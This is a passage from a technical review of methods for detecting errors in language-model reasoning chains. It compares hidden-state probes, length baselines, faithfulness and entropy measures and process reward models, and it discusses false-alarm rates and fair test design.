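However, this ordering depends on the probe. Another probe, trained on rollout success rates, reversed it using the same hidden states. For the 8B model, the original probe scored a chain lost at one step above a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the other probe. The two probes also differed in other parts of their training, so the difference in labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

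#### Finding the step where the chain was lost

The fatal step usually comes late in these chains, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that always places the fatal step at the same fraction of the chain's length. With a fraction of 0.75, the rule would pick step 15 of a 21-step chain. A guess counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the labelled step.

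| Model and what the probe learned to predict | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, the fatal step itself | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B, the same, tested on a separate set of labels | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 8B, rollout success rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the rule. The difference in the top row is small enough to call a tie, although the probe scored below the rule in all ten training runs. Under one training setting, averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0), so the probes probably pick up a little more than length.

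The team also tested a measure much closer to drift, the distance between each step's hidden state and those of correct chains for the same problem. Its AUROC for picking out the fatal step was 0.55 to 0.56, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the step's position alone. This adds to the doubts about GeoReason, whose usable version failed to transfer between models.

Noise in the labels may favour the length rule. If the true chance of recovery is 2% throughout a chain, eight independent rollouts will include at least one success 15% of the time, and one is enough to pass the 10% threshold. The labelled step comes after the last such success, so these chance successes shift the labels towards the end. With 16 rollouts, passing the threshold takes two successes, which would happen only 4% of the time, and more than 70% of the labelled steps were checked with 16. An extraction error also meant that,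 in about half of the chains, the hidden state read for the final step came from an earlier one. Better labels and correctly aligned states might therefore let a probe beat the length rule.

### Predicting errors from the first step

A probe that can predict a wrong answer before the chain has had time to drift must be detecting something other than drift. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B as it solved MATH-500 problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.787 using only the first step and 0.800 using the end of the chain. Both results come from 89 chains, and the interval for the first step runs from 0.634 to 0.840.

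Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a model knowing from the first step that its reasoning will fail. The question's difficulty is a simpler explanation, because the hidden state after one step also reflects the question. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study in which a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the chain begins, could separate the problems a model would solve from those it would fail. Yuan and colleagues don't report this baseline.

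They do compare right and wrong chains for the same problem, but apparently using scores for whole chains rather than first steps. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong chains. The average scores differed by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores are normally distributed. For Qwen2.5-3B, this AUROC is about 0.65, far below the headline 0.953 on a separate set of 200 problems. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the difference was in the opposite direction but not significant.

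The headline figure has another problem. Qwen2.5-72B answered only 33% of the questions correctly, compared with 53% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Its probe nevertheless had the highest AUROC, 0.977. The largest model's low accuracy suggests that many of its "wrong" chains were unfinished or in a format that the grader didn't recognize. A probe on the last token could detect either of these without detecting any error in the reasoning.

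#### The comparison with text

A classifier trained on the words of the first step had an AUROC of 0.590, about 0.20 below the probe. Yuan and colleagues call this gap "genuine concealment". But the classifier used word frequencies, which are poorly suited to recognizing difficulty or checking arithmetic, and it had little training data. The eleven text features used by Subhnil and colleagues came within 0.04 of their probe, although those features describe whole chains, not just the first step. The gap may therefore reflect the choice of text classifier more than hidden knowledge. The two scores may also come from different chains, since the comparison lists 200 problems and the probe's 0.787 comes from 89.

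#### Testing whether the signal is causal

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to correct errors in four ways:

- Removing the probe's error direction from the hidden states changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing from 12 chains by the probe's score gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking for a second attempt lowered accuracy by 3 points. When the researchers asked only after answers they knew to be wrong, it rose by 1.
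- Blending in hidden states from a correct chain, in equal parts, reduced accuracy from 65% to 0% for the 3B model and from 33% to 7% for the 7B model.

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. The selection test instead supports the difficulty explanation, since a probe that mainly recognizes hard questions won't help choose among chains for the same question.

The blending test is weaker evidence. Hidden states from one text probably don't fit at the same positions in another, so the output could collapse regardless of the error signal. In one variant, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which also goes against the conclusion. The percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, though, so the gain may be only two more problems solved.

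*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) shows that transferred hidden states can be useful. The researchers took the hidden state of a single token from a reasoning chain and inserted it when the same model had to answer without reasoning. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 8.7%, but at least one insertion produced the right answer on 99.5% of GSM8K problems, including most of those where the original chain was wrong.

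That near-perfect figure is generous because each problem allowed many attempts, one for every token in half of the model's layers. Individual insertions worked about a third of the time with tokens from the first quarter of a chain and 22% of the time with tokens from the last quarter. Random vectors of the same length reproduced about a fifth of the successes. The experiment transfers information about the solution rather than an error signal, so it doesn't directly contradict Yuan and colleagues. But it shows that a failed transfer isn't enough to rule out a causal role for hidden states.

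### Unfaithful chains and uncertain answers

A chain can also depart from the model's actual reasoning. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) use a language model to identify which earlier steps justify each later step and the answer. They then measure how much the model's predictions depend on steps outside that set. They treat the chain as less faithful when those steps account for a larger share of the total dependence.

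To check the measure, they gave Qwen3-30B its own previous answer, said that an expert agreed with it, and instructed the model not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of its answers rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, as it should if the measure detects hidden influences.

The table shows how answer-level unfaithfulness relates to the entropy of the answer's tokens and to wrong answers. The AUROCs are converted from the published effect sizes.

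| Dataset | Rank correlation with answer entropy | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Unfaithful answers were therefore more uncertain on all three datasets, but not consistently more likely to be wrong. The correlation with entropy held for all five models tested, but it may be partly built into the measure. If the justifying steps already make the model certain of its answer, the entropy is near zero and the other steps can hardly change the prediction.

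Liu and colleagues also measured the share of a model's dependence that falls on steps that don't lead to the answer. That share had no consistent relation to correctness either. Removing all such steps and regenerating the answer changed accuracy by at most half a point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Deleting abandoned branches clearly helped in the experiment by Feng, Kempe and colleagues, but that experiment used only chains that had ended in wrong answers.

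Changes in uncertainty along a chain can also fail to distinguish right chains from wrong ones. Feng, Kempe and colleagues cut reasoning models' chains at several points and sampled eight quick answers at each. The entropy of these answers fell in much the same way in right and wrong chains and was low by the end of both. In Cochran's results, by contrast, entropy at the last step was usually the best predictor. The results may differ because reasoning models more often reach wrong answers with high confidence.

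### Process reward models and critics

Process reward models and critics (language models that look for mistakes in a solution) check the content of each step, so they can catch the wrong arithmetic in chain B. A drift score that aims to locate errors should be compared with them on ProcessBench, using ProcessBench's F1 score. GeoReason's published results on ProcessBench use a different measure, so they can't be used for this comparison.

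A critic and a rollout can give different results for which step matters, as they might for the 38 in chain C. Subhnil and colleagues point out that in long chains that revise earlier work, the first invalid step may not be the one that makes a right answer unreachable. ProcessBench solutions are short, so a high score there doesn't show that a critic can follow a long chain with many withdrawn claims.

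### What a flag means when errors are rare

Even a useful detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chains are wrong, and a detector catches half of the wrong chains and falsely flags 20% of the right ones. It flags 25 wrong chains and 190 right ones, so only 25 of its 215 flags, or 11.6%, are correct. The same detector looks much better when errors are common:

| Wrong chains per 1,000 | Wrong chains flagged | Right chains flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
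|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 190 | 11.6% |
| 200 | 100 | 160 | 38.5% |
| 500 | 250 | 100 | 71.4% |

This flag's AUROC is 0.65 in every row because AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. In the first row, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 2.6% for half the flags to be correct. Many of the studies above used small models or hard problems, so a large share of the answers were wrong. On a more accurate model, a larger share of their detectors' flags would be false alarms.

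A flagged chain has an 11.6% chance of being wrong, more than double the 5% chance for a random chain. That may justify sampling another answer but not rejecting the original. Of the 785 chains that the detector doesn't flag, 25 (3.2%) are still wrong.

Althoubi tested whether weighting votes by confidence signals improves the choice of an answer. Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, no weighted vote beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five combinations looked significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighting changed the winner in only 1.5% of cases, so even a signal with a good AUROC could rarely help.

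### Designing a fair test

A convincing test of a drift score would follow these steps:

1. Keep all chains for a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data.
2. Report chain length, a measure of difficulty and a simple text classifier as baselines, using the same chains.
3. Compare right and wrong chains for the same problem, then remove the effect of length.
4. Compute confidence intervals by resampling problems, because chains for one problem aren't independent.
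5. Fix the score's direction and threshold in advance, then test it on a new dataset and a model that played no part in its development.
6. Count unfinished chains separately from finished ones with wrong answers.

Subhnil and colleagues show that how the data is split can affect a conclusion. When they split their data by chain instead of by problem, 97.6% of the test chains shared a problem with a training chain. The probe's AUROC barely changed, but for the 4B model, the difference in miss rates between chains lost at one step and near misses rose from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points, above the 8-point minimum they had set in advance.

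A regression can remove the effect of length, but other differences between naturally long and short chains remain. *U-Space* (2026) adds a controlled test that keeps the question and answer fixed and lengthens the reasoning without adding information that should change the model's certainty. If a score changes systematically, it is responding to the extra text.

Sample size matters most when errors are rare. If a detector catches half of only 50 wrong chains, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 36% to 64%, even if every chain comes from a different problem.

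Testing on a new model also shows whether the score's relationship to correctness has reversed. In Althoubi's study, a higher probability for the answer went with right answers when Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode was off but with wrong answers when it was on, even though the model's parameters were the same. A threshold chosen in one mode would therefore have rejected the better answers in the other.

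### Access to frontier models

Users of the most capable commercial models can't run many of these measures. According to *SELFDOUBT* (2026), interfaces to proprietary reasoning models expose neither logits nor the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. Users therefore can't compute entropy or JSD over the reasoning, and without the model's weights they can't train probes on its hidden states. Developers can compute all of these for their own models.

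The evidence for such measures therefore comes mainly from open models. Mallappa tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Subhnil and colleagues tested models with 4 and 8 billion, and the largest that Yuan and colleagues tested had 72 billion. An exception is Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model in the study of causal relationships, but that test covered only chain length, and longer chains did slightly better.

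*SELFDOUBT* proposes a measure that needs only one written chain. It compares how often the model expresses doubt with how often it explicitly checks its work, on the idea that checking can offset doubt. This could work for a commercial model if the provider returns the full chain. A summary might omit the doubts and checks. The number of reasoning tokens, if the provider reports it, could then be the only one of these signals available from a single attempt.
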